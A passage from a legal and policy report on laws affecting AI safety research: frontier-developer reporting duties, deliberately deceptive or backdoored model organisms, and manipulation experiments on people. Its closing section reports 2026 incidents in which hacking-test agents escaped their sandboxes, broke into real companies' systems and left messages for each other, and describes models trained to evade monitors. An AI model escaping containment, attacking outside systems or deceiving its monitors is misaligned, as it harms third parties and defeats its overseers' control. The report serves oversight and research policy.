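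A challenger would first have to show that training involves speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies well to the sample conversations a team writes, but less well to the weights, which are numbers that people don't read for ideas. It's also unclear whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge hearing Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that they did.

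If training does involve speech, a ban on encouraging suicide is hard to defend under the First Amendment. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the part of a state law that banned "encouraging" or "advising" suicide, though it upheld the ban on "assisting" one. The defendant, a former nurse, had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves, and two of them died. A law against training a model to say similar things to a simulated user would be considerably harder to defend, because no real person is deceived or harmed.

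States would answer that a ban on training regulates how companies make a product and only incidentally affects speech. Courts uphold such laws much more readily. This argument is strong for a mass-market companion app with a record of hurting children. But the more a state relies on protecting the people who talk to a chatbot, the harder it is to explain why the ban should also cover a chatbot that nobody talks to. A ban on public release protects the same children and restricts less, which is why the committee's version of the GUARD Act is much safer constitutionally than the original. The committee's version also replaces "encourages" and "promotes" with "solicits" and "induces," which are closer to the solicitation that governments may punish. The comparison to solicitation is imperfect because suicide itself is generally not a crime.

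The vagueness argument rests on a separate requirement that a criminal law give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and not leave police and prosecutors to decide that for themselves. Tennessee's original bill was easy to challenge on this ground because whether a user "would feel" that they could make friends with a chatbot depends on the user, and a developer can't know the answer while training the model. The original GUARD Act had a similar weakness in "poses a risk," because almost any general chatbot poses some risk of saying something sexual to a child. A knowledge requirement can sometimes save a vague law, since it protects people who had no idea that they were breaking it, but it helps very little when the law doesn't make clear what a person has to know.

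The drafters anticipated these challenges. The GUARD Act includes a finding that protecting children from AI companions is "a compelling governmental interest," a phrase from the strict scrutiny test, and a clause that preserves the rest of the Act if a court strikes down one part. Under the Texas law, courts may not interpret its chapter as imposing any requirement that adversely affects free speech. None of these provisions binds a judge deciding whether the laws are constitutional. Civil liberties and privacy groups have criticized the GUARD Act for language they consider too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*.

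A research team shouldn't rely heavily on any of these arguments. Courts protect the publication of results much more clearly than the experiment, and a constitutional defense may succeed only after an arrest and several years of litigation. The academics in *Sandvig* showed that researchers can sometimes sue before they start work, but they spent years in court before learning that their project was legal. Few universities would fund a lawsuit like that for one model organism, and a laboratory whose staff faced a sentence of 15 years or more would probably drop the project or move it to another state.

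## Frontier-developer laws, 2025 to 2026: reporting duties and their exceptions for research

Between September 2025 and July 2026, four states passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Unlike the chatbot bills, which sought to ban a kind of model, these laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Companies that break them face civil penalties. A safety team at such a company needs to know whether a model it has deliberately trained to deceive counts as an incident.

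### What the four laws require

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A model trained with fewer operations is not a "frontier model," however capable it is.

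New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy these definitions almost word for word. Section 2 of Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Public Act 26-15, 2026) uses the same thresholds but imposes much lighter duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | October 1, 2026; internal reporting channel due by January 1, 2027 |
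| Main duties of a large developer | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports, a disclosure statement filed with the state | All of California's and New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Whistleblower protection |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No duty to report |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,000 |

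The framework describes how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

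Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents in these three states, but the main penalties apply only to large ones.

Unlike the other three laws, section 2 of Connecticut's law does not require developers to publish a framework, although Disclose.io's review of state AI bills lists the law among those that do. The legislature's research office, OLR (2026), labels the section "frontier developer employee whistleblower protections."

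### When a model deceives its developer

California, New York and Illinois list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. A contained experiment does not cause the actual harm that three of them require: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

The fourth type of incident doesn't require harm. It occurs when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

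Suppose a company trains a model to switch off its monitoring software and lie about it, then tests whether a detector notices. The test is clearly an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, so the company does not have to report it. The exception covers the training less clearly, because if the model first deceives the monitor during training, a literal reader of the statute could say that no evaluation had begun. The company should therefore describe the training and the test in one written protocol, as stages of the same evaluation. It could also argue that behavior it planted shows only that the training worked, not that catastrophic risk has increased.

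The words "this behavior" are a tighter limit, because they cover only the deception that the evaluation was meant to produce. As the insecure-code experiments showed, narrow training can cause misbehavior that nobody planned. If a model trained to write insecure code also began falsifying the logs its developer uses to monitor it, the exception probably wouldn't cover the falsification. The company would then have to decide whether the falsification showed materially increased catastrophic risk. This limit is sensible because regulators most need to hear about unplanned deception.

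In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. That leaves little time to determine whether strange behavior was deliberately trained or is new. It would help to have a list of everything the team trained into the model and an unmodified copy for comparison. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a company that is unsure whether to report loses fairly little by doing so.

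The team can also avoid the question by using a small model, because the reporting duty covers only frontier models. California and Illinois still encourage developers to report incidents involving other models.

### Duties that apply without an incident

The framework probably affects everyday research more than the incident rules do. It must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering and manages the risks of using its models internally. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined. The weights of a frontier model deliberately trained to be dangerous are unreleased weights too, so an employee who copies them to a less secure machine could put the company in violation even if nobody steals them.

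The laws also affect what a company says about its results. A large developer that uses malicious fine-tuning in its framework's risk assessments has to publish a summary of the results when it deploys the model. It can redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it generally has to explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company whose worst-case test produced expert-level help with a weapon would take a legal risk by announcing that the model was harmless.

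This makes published test results more trustworthy, but it also gives a company a reason not to run the most alarming tests. The Illinois audits only partly solve this problem, because the auditor checks whether the company follows a framework that the company itself writes.

Whistleblower protection in California, Illinois and Connecticut covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of these incidents, probably including many who build model organisms. The company can't punish them for reporting, with reasonable cause, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Outside testers don't get this protection. Any member of the public can report an incident in California, New York or Illinois, but these laws don't stop a company from suing or banning a tester who does.

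### Exceptions for sharing and for universities

A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. In California and New York, "deploy" doesn't include giving the model to someone else primarily to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore send a model organism to an outside evaluator without publishing a report.

Illinois adds "researching" to that exception. The extra word would help if a company lent a backdoored model to a university group to test the group's own detection tool, because the group would arguably be evaluating the tool and not the model. None of these exceptions entitles an outside researcher to receive a model.

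New York is the only one of the four states with a university exemption. It covers "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also covers Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research in the state. It does not cover independent researchers, nonprofit laboratories or universities outside New York. But the act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and therefore does not regulate much of the work at universities outside the state.

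The exemption matters very little for now, because university laboratories don't normally use anything like 10²⁶ operations on a training run. It would matter a lot if one did, because many research universities have revenue above $500 million and, without the exemption, could become large frontier developers as soon as they crossed the computing threshold.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final New York act also leaves out distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. A model organism made by distillation is therefore unlikely to create any duty under the act.

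### Case A in three settings

If a large frontier developer trains the case A backdoor into a copy of its own frontier model, the copy is also a frontier model, because the computing total includes the original training. The backdoor still isn't a critical safety incident, because it targets whoever asked for the code rather than the developer's monitoring, and the team triggers it only in tests designed to do so.

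That could change if the copy got into the company's ordinary work. Suppose engineers unknowingly used it to write monitoring software, and the planted flaws let other models go undetected. The deception would then be happening outside the evaluation, and the company might have to report it within 72 hours in New York or Illinois. Labeling the copy clearly and keeping it on a separate server would help prevent this.

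If the company posted the backdoored weights for anyone to download, it would be deploying a substantially modified model. Its transparency report would have to state the model's intended uses and any restrictions, which the company should disclose anyway. A large developer would also have to include summaries of its risk assessments.

A university laboratory that fine-tunes an open-weight model has none of these duties. The fine-tuning run in the earlier EU example used nearly 80 million times less computing power than the threshold. If the original developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations, a state could argue that those operations count toward the laboratory's total and make it a frontier developer. The California and New York definitions mostly rule this out because they refer to the computing power "the person has used." The Illinois definition omits those words and is a little less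 clear, but a court would probably reach the same result.

An independent researcher doing the same work also has no duties, and so doesn't need an exemption. In practice, though, a university has a better chance of persuading a company to trust it with access to closed models.

### What disclose.io found and what it inferred

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examined the wording of ten measures in seven states, including these four laws. It found no offense or liability for researchers in any of them, and no safe harbor for authorized, good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. The text of the four enacted laws supports both findings.

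The review also compared how the bills describe cyberattacks. Michigan's HB 4668 and another Illinois bill, HB 3506, refer to an attack "conducted by or assisted by" a model, whether or not the computer's owner gave permission. California's wording is narrower because it covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. But an automated agent may work unsupervised for hours during a test the owner has approved, and California, New York and Illinois don't define "cyberattack."

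Connecticut's law defines "cyberattack" as requiring both access without authorization, or beyond what the owner authorized, and damage to the integrity or availability of data or a system. A hacking model that attacks the team's own practice machines therefore isn't carrying out a cyberattack. Courts elsewhere might well read the word the same way without a definition, but a company's lawyers would find it easier to rely on a written one.

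Disclose.io also suggests, in what it labels an inference, that honest researchers may get more refusals, even though their work is far below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, which gives them another reason to block requests that look like hacking, and a filter often can't tell an authorized tester from a criminal, as NIST's draft guidelines on misuse acknowledge.

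This is plausible but has little evidence so far. Companies were already refusing such requests before these laws, and commercial filters blocked Hugging Face staff who were investigating the July 2026 intrusion. Disclose.io gives no measurements of refusals before and after SB 53 took effect. The laws don't require any particular filter, and a company could write an exception for authorized research into its framework. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own commitments, it also has a reason to keep them modest.

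Disclose.io wants other states to copy Connecticut's definition. It also proposes a clause saying that nothing in the act "requires a frontier developer to restrict, refuse or monitor use of a model" when the purpose is "good-faith security research on systems the user is authorized to test." The clause wouldn't change any legal duty, since the acts don't require such restrictions now, but a company's lawyers could cite it if an auditor asked why the company allowed such use. It would help the team in case C more than the team in case A, because using a model to attack a practice server is research on a system, and it's doubtful that training a backdoor into a model hosted by a company also qualifies.

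Third, it asks companies to publish their rules on research access and explain what counts as a "vetted" researcher, so that people without an institution can qualify.

### Federal bills that would displace the state laws

Congress could preempt these state laws, since a valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft also required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that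 the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bill for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. According to disclose.io, the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in the subjects it covers, and it has no provision on security research. It had not had a hearing by late August, and neither chamber appears to have passed it by early December. Like the GUARD Act, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress acts first.

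President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, including through a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so companies should plan to comply with the New York and Illinois laws in January.

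Even without preemption, federal rules could replace some of the state duties. California and New York can let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, and Illinois has a similar arrangement for federal standards that also require independent audits. If Congress writes such a standard, company safety teams should watch whether it keeps the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception. Without that exception, a federal duty to report every deceptive model would make unplanned cases hard to find among reports of experiments that worked as intended.

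## Manipulation experiments on human participants, 2025 to 2026

The frontier-developer laws mostly concern a company's duties to the state, but a team that lets people talk to a manipulative model also has duties to those people. The model may mislead or upset them, or persuade them to make a bad decision, and the team keeps a record of what they said. The team is therefore exposed to research-ethics rules, data-protection law and ordinary claims for compensation, which it could largely avoid if the model were tested only on other models.

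### The US rules on human subjects

The main American rules on research with human participants are in Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and researchers call their core the Common Rule. According to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the rules apply to such research when a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates it. A human subject must be a living individual, so a simulated user doesn't count.

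Researchers normally have to explain a study's purpose before anyone agrees to take part, which would spoil many manipulation experiments. The rules allow deception in two ways.

One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting effect. The researchers must also have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. They may deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose only if participants are told beforehand that they will be unaware of it or misled about it, and agree to that. Further conditions govern how the team handles identifiable answers. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), guidance from a federal advisory committee, explains that ethics board review would add little protection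 when the risk is low and people have agreed in advance.

The condition about lasting effects may be a problem for studies of persuasive chatbots. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot that was told to act as a neutral ethics coach while pushing each person's judgment of an immoral event in a direction it did not disclose. A board would have to decide whether the lasting changes the study reported are also significant and adverse.

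The other route is full review by an institutional review board, a committee of at least five people that includes a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution. The board can let researchers leave information out of the consent form if:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life;
- the team could not practicably do the research otherwise;
- the change won't harm participants' rights and welfare;
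- participants get the missing information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

If the research uses identifiable private information, the team must also show that it could not practicably use anonymous data instead.

The board weighs the risks to participants against the value of the knowledge. But under the rules, it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, so it isn't meant to assess whether a published training method would help propagandists.

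Breaking the Common Rule is not in itself a crime. A board can stop the study, and the funding agency can withdraw its support.

### Why a company laboratory may fall outside them

A company that pays for its own research usually doesn't have to follow the Common Rule. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 690,000 users to see whether this changed the emotions in their own posts. The users had not specifically agreed to the experiment. The results appeared in 2014 with two co-authors from Cornell, and the journal acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the rule.

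A company can still have other duties. Maryland requires anyone who does research on human subjects there to follow the federal rules, regardless of who funds it. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, which might include secretly testing a manipulative chatbot on customers. A university partner may also need approval from its own review board.

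Google DeepMind put its manipulation study under an internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics. This is good practice, and the committee's records would help in a lawsuit, but a company can change or abolish a committee it set up voluntarily.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to one of 19 models, and the team compared the changes with those in a control group.

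To make the models more persuasive, the team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a separate model that predicted how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open models, this increased the effect on opinions by 2.32 percentage points but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

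The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinions by 15.9 points. In those conversations, 29.7% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods may be a byproduct, because telling one model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. A team that trains a model to persuade should therefore expect it to make false statements even without being told to, and should mention this in the consent form.

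Committees at Oxford, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute approved the research. Participants read a consent form saying they might talk to an AI model, and were debriefed at the end. Even so, conversations with GPT-4o still had between 36% and 42% of their effect on participants' political opinions a month later. A lasting change in political opinion isn't obviously an injury, but a board can't assume that the influence ends with the session.

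### DeepMind's invented funds and charities

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies in Britain, the United States and India on public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. Others talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. A third group read information cards instead.

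The team invented almost everything at stake. In the finance study, participants believed they were testing an investment platform and chose between two fictitious funds. They could then risk a bonus of about a dollar on their choice. In the policy study, they could give up some or all of a $3 bonus to a charity that did not exist, and the team barred them from leaving the browser window so they couldn't look it up. The team then debriefed everyone with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

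The model's effects were strongest in finance. Among people who had initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the version told to manipulate, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. In health, the version with only a hidden goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The results also differed by country, so a board can't infer from one safe trial that the same chatbot will be safe on another subject or with other people.

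The version that was told not to deceive still used manipulative techniques in 8.8% of its replies, compared with 30.3% for the version told to use them. Yet the two versions often changed people's minds about equally. A team that only gives its chatbot a hidden goal therefore can't truthfully promise participants that the chatbot won't manipulate them.

Akbulut and colleagues kept the harm below the "significant harm" threshold in the EU AI Act's ban because they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. It is therefore unclear how well the results predict manipulation when someone's savings or health are at stake.

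### A model with its safeguards removed

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to the volunteer stage of case B. In its first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a copy of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had almost entirely removed through training. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it.

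MIT treated the research as exempt, and the consent form warned participants that the information might be inaccurate. Participants who had been misled then had a second conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims from the first. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

This is strong evidence for a debriefing that corrects specific claims, though a rating taken right after the correction doesn't establish how long the effect lasts. The misleading conversations also increased belief in conspiracy theories that participants hadn't discussed, so a thorough debriefing should warn about those too.

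The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points, slightly less than the retrained copy, but the difference was not statistically significant. An ethics board could reasonably ask why volunteers need to interact with a retrained model if a prompt produces a similar effect. The answer depends on the model. Newer ones may refuse the prompt, as GPT-5.2 almost always did in the same research, and training helped the small open model in the Hackenburg experiments much more than it helped the commercial ones.

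### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released.

The system wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and a model selected the best one. Some replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had changed people's minds. Others used guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. The AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 42.9% of the comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed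 as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the plan and called it "exceptionally challenging." 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But this advice was not legally binding. The researchers told no participants and broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. Their instructions to the model that profiled users falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

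The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. They apologized for breaking the rule but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify the violation. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's users on April 26. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying that the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also permanently stopped using the data. The university promised to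 review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. No lawsuit seems to have followed.

The researchers had a fair scientific reason to use a real forum, since paid survey volunteers may not argue as people do there. But this doesn't explain why they couldn't ask the moderators, who said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. The researchers also didn't need to invent personas such as a rape survivor. Under the Common Rule, the experiment could not have used the exemption for benign interventions, because nobody had agreed to take part, and a review board would have struggled to classify the use of those personas as minimal risk.

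### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organizations established in the EU, wherever their participants live, and to organizations elsewhere that monitor the behavior of people in the EU. Britain has kept very similar rules. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR prohibits organizations from using "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, political opinions, religious beliefs and health, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and scientific research under a law that provides suitable safeguards. Manipulation studies often collect such data. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded participants' ideology and party, and Akbulut and colleagues asked people in the health study to choose a concern such as sleep or digestion.

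Consent to take part in an experiment is separate from consent to the use of one's data, which requires the team to say what it will use the data for. The team can honestly write "research on how people make decisions with AI" without revealing the chatbot's hidden goal. But if it says it is testing an investment product and relies on that consent, a regulator could find the consent invalid because participants did not know what they were agreeing to. A university may be able to rely on a research provision in national law instead of consent, but it must still describe its purposes truthfully.

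Guessing sensitive facts can count as processing them, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the special protection extends to data that reveal such facts indirectly. Another exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves. It might apply to a Reddit user's posts, but it fits a model's guess about that user's ethnicity much less well. Swiss law was the Zurich team's first concern because Switzerland is outside the EU, but the GDPR could also apply to the team's profiling of users in the EU.

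The simplest protection is to collect less personal data. In the Hackenburg experiments, giving models personal information increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Few teams need to take on the legal burden of political profiles for so small an effect, unless they are studying personalization.

### When a participant is harmed

A harmed participant can sue for negligence, but must generally prove that the researchers owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused an injury. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), a case about children in a lead paint study, Maryland's highest court held that a consent agreement can create a contract, and that federal research rules can create duties to participants. Under the Common Rule, a consent form can't release researchers from liability for negligence.

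Participants often cannot win a claim just by showing that they were deceived. In *Looney v. Moore* (2018), a federal appeals court applying Alabama law rejected families' claim over inadequate consent to a medical trial because they could not prove that the trial had caused an injury. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for distress alone. In the EU, the GDPR allows compensation for distress caused by a violation of the regulation, however minor the distress, but the person must still prove some damage.

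An experiment about a fictitious fund and a one-dollar bonus is therefore unlikely to produce a large claim. The more serious dangers are that a participant acts on the chatbot's advice after the session, for example by stopping a medicine or moving their savings, or that the conversation worsens an existing crisis. Evidence that the researchers foresaw the risk and did nothing about it would seriously weaken their defense.

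### What the precautions cost

| Precaution | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Any harm to participants | No evidence that a person would change their mind |
| Archived debates | Deceiving people in a live forum | No back-and-forth conversation |
| Small, invented stakes | Serious loss | Weak evidence about important decisions |
| Screening | Harm to people known to be vulnerable | No evidence about those most at risk |
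| A warning in the consent form | Deception without agreement | More suspicious participants |
| A ban on false statements | Many false beliefs | A test of persuasion more than of manipulation |
| Corrective debriefing | Some lasting false beliefs | No clean measure of how long the effect would have lasted |

Tests with simulated users can mislead even about what a chatbot will say to real people. When Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants, the version of the chatbot told to manipulate did so in 64.5% of its replies, more than twice the rate with real people. Staff who read the transcripts may also see disturbing material, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) advises researchers to plan for that.

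OpenAI has tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, without posting anything there. This avoids the worst problem in the Zurich experiment, but testing single written arguments can understate how persuasive a chatbot is. In the Hackenburg experiments, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message from the same model.

Warning participants reduces the persuasive effect less than researchers might fear. Participants in the conspiracy experiment knew that the information might be inaccurate, and the model still moved them by 13.6 points. The experiment had no group without the warning, though, so the effect might have been larger without it. Banning false statements reduces the effect much more clearly. When Costello and colleagues told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds.

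Screening participants also creates legal risk. A questionnaire about depression collects health data, and a team that learns someone is at risk will find it harder to defend doing nothing. The team should ask only what it needs to know and decide beforehand how to respond to a worrying answer.

### Case B: the volunteer stage

The team in case B starts with simulated users, so it may not have needed an ethics board at first. If the project is federally funded, the Common Rule requires a board's review and the funding agency's approval before human participants join, unless the stage involving them is exempt. A company team that funds its own work should get an independent review anyway.

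A small-stakes game, such as dividing a few dollars, resembles one of the Common Rule's examples of a benign intervention and falls outside the Texas ban. But a chatbot trained to exploit guilt or loneliness could easily upset or embarrass people, so the team should ask for full review instead of assuming the study is exempt.

The team needs a good reason to use a retrained model instead of a prompted one. One reason may be that training lets the team test its safety filter against more finely graded levels of manipulation. The team can run most of these tests on simulated users, then test a few versions on people to check whether the simulation was accurate. Starting with the weakest version and a small group would let the team stop early if something went wrong.

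A retrained model may also do things that the board never approved. After the insecure-code experiments, the team can't assume that a model trained to manipulate people in a game will limit its harmful behavior to the game. The team should put a separate filter between the model and the volunteers to block any mention of self-harm and any dangerous advice, and have someone ready to end a session. The filter being studied can't also serve as this safeguard, because the experiment depends on letting some manipulation through. Blocking messages makes the test slightly less realistic, but the team can record the blocked messages and report them separately.

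The consent form can state that the chatbot may try to mislead the volunteer and that the researchers will not explain how until the end. For volunteers in Europe, the researchers should choose a game unrelated to politics or health and ask people not to enter personal details.

Afterwards, the team should correct each false claim, check that the volunteer has understood, and offer to delete their data. It should also contact volunteers a few weeks later, because the Hackenburg results suggest that some of the influence could outlast the session. If the study unexpectedly harms a volunteer, a federally funded institution has to report the problem promptly to its board and the funding agency, and the board can suspend the study.

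## Tests and trained models that reach the outside world, 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had broken into the systems of organizations that, unlike volunteers in a manipulation study, didn't know about the tests and hadn't agreed to take part.

A good purpose protects researchers least when a test or trained model reaches the outside world. Research exclusions and criminal intent requirements depend on what the researchers meant to do, but civil law is largely about who should pay for a loss. A company that loses control of its customers' data suffers the same loss whether a thief or a safety team caused it. A research purpose can help a team show that it committed no crime, but it doesn't answer a claim that the team was careless.

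Both companies had switched off safeguards to measure what these models could do without them. Unlike the teams in cases A to C, they had not set out to train harmful behavior into the models.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a difficult hacking test on several models, including an internal research model it never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged deliberately leaving off the safeguards it uses in its products. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the test answers. California's attorney general later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

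Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had already told law enforcement but didn't know whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on July 21. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. How OpenAI found out could matter in court as evidence of how closely it was watching its test.

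Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

The most legally important detail in OpenAI's August account is that in late May an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant these findings were, and the hacking tests resumed after they made some repairs.

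### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told its Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

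One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. The third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic discovered a fourth case in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

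Anthropic notified the first three organizations on July 27, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it managed to reach had not noticed them. A victim who never learns of a break-in can't sue over it, so by disclosing the incidents Anthropic created legal exposure that might not otherwise have existed.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, discounting considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. One model had recognized that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

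A government tester had a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model took unauthorized actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### What regulators and plaintiffs did

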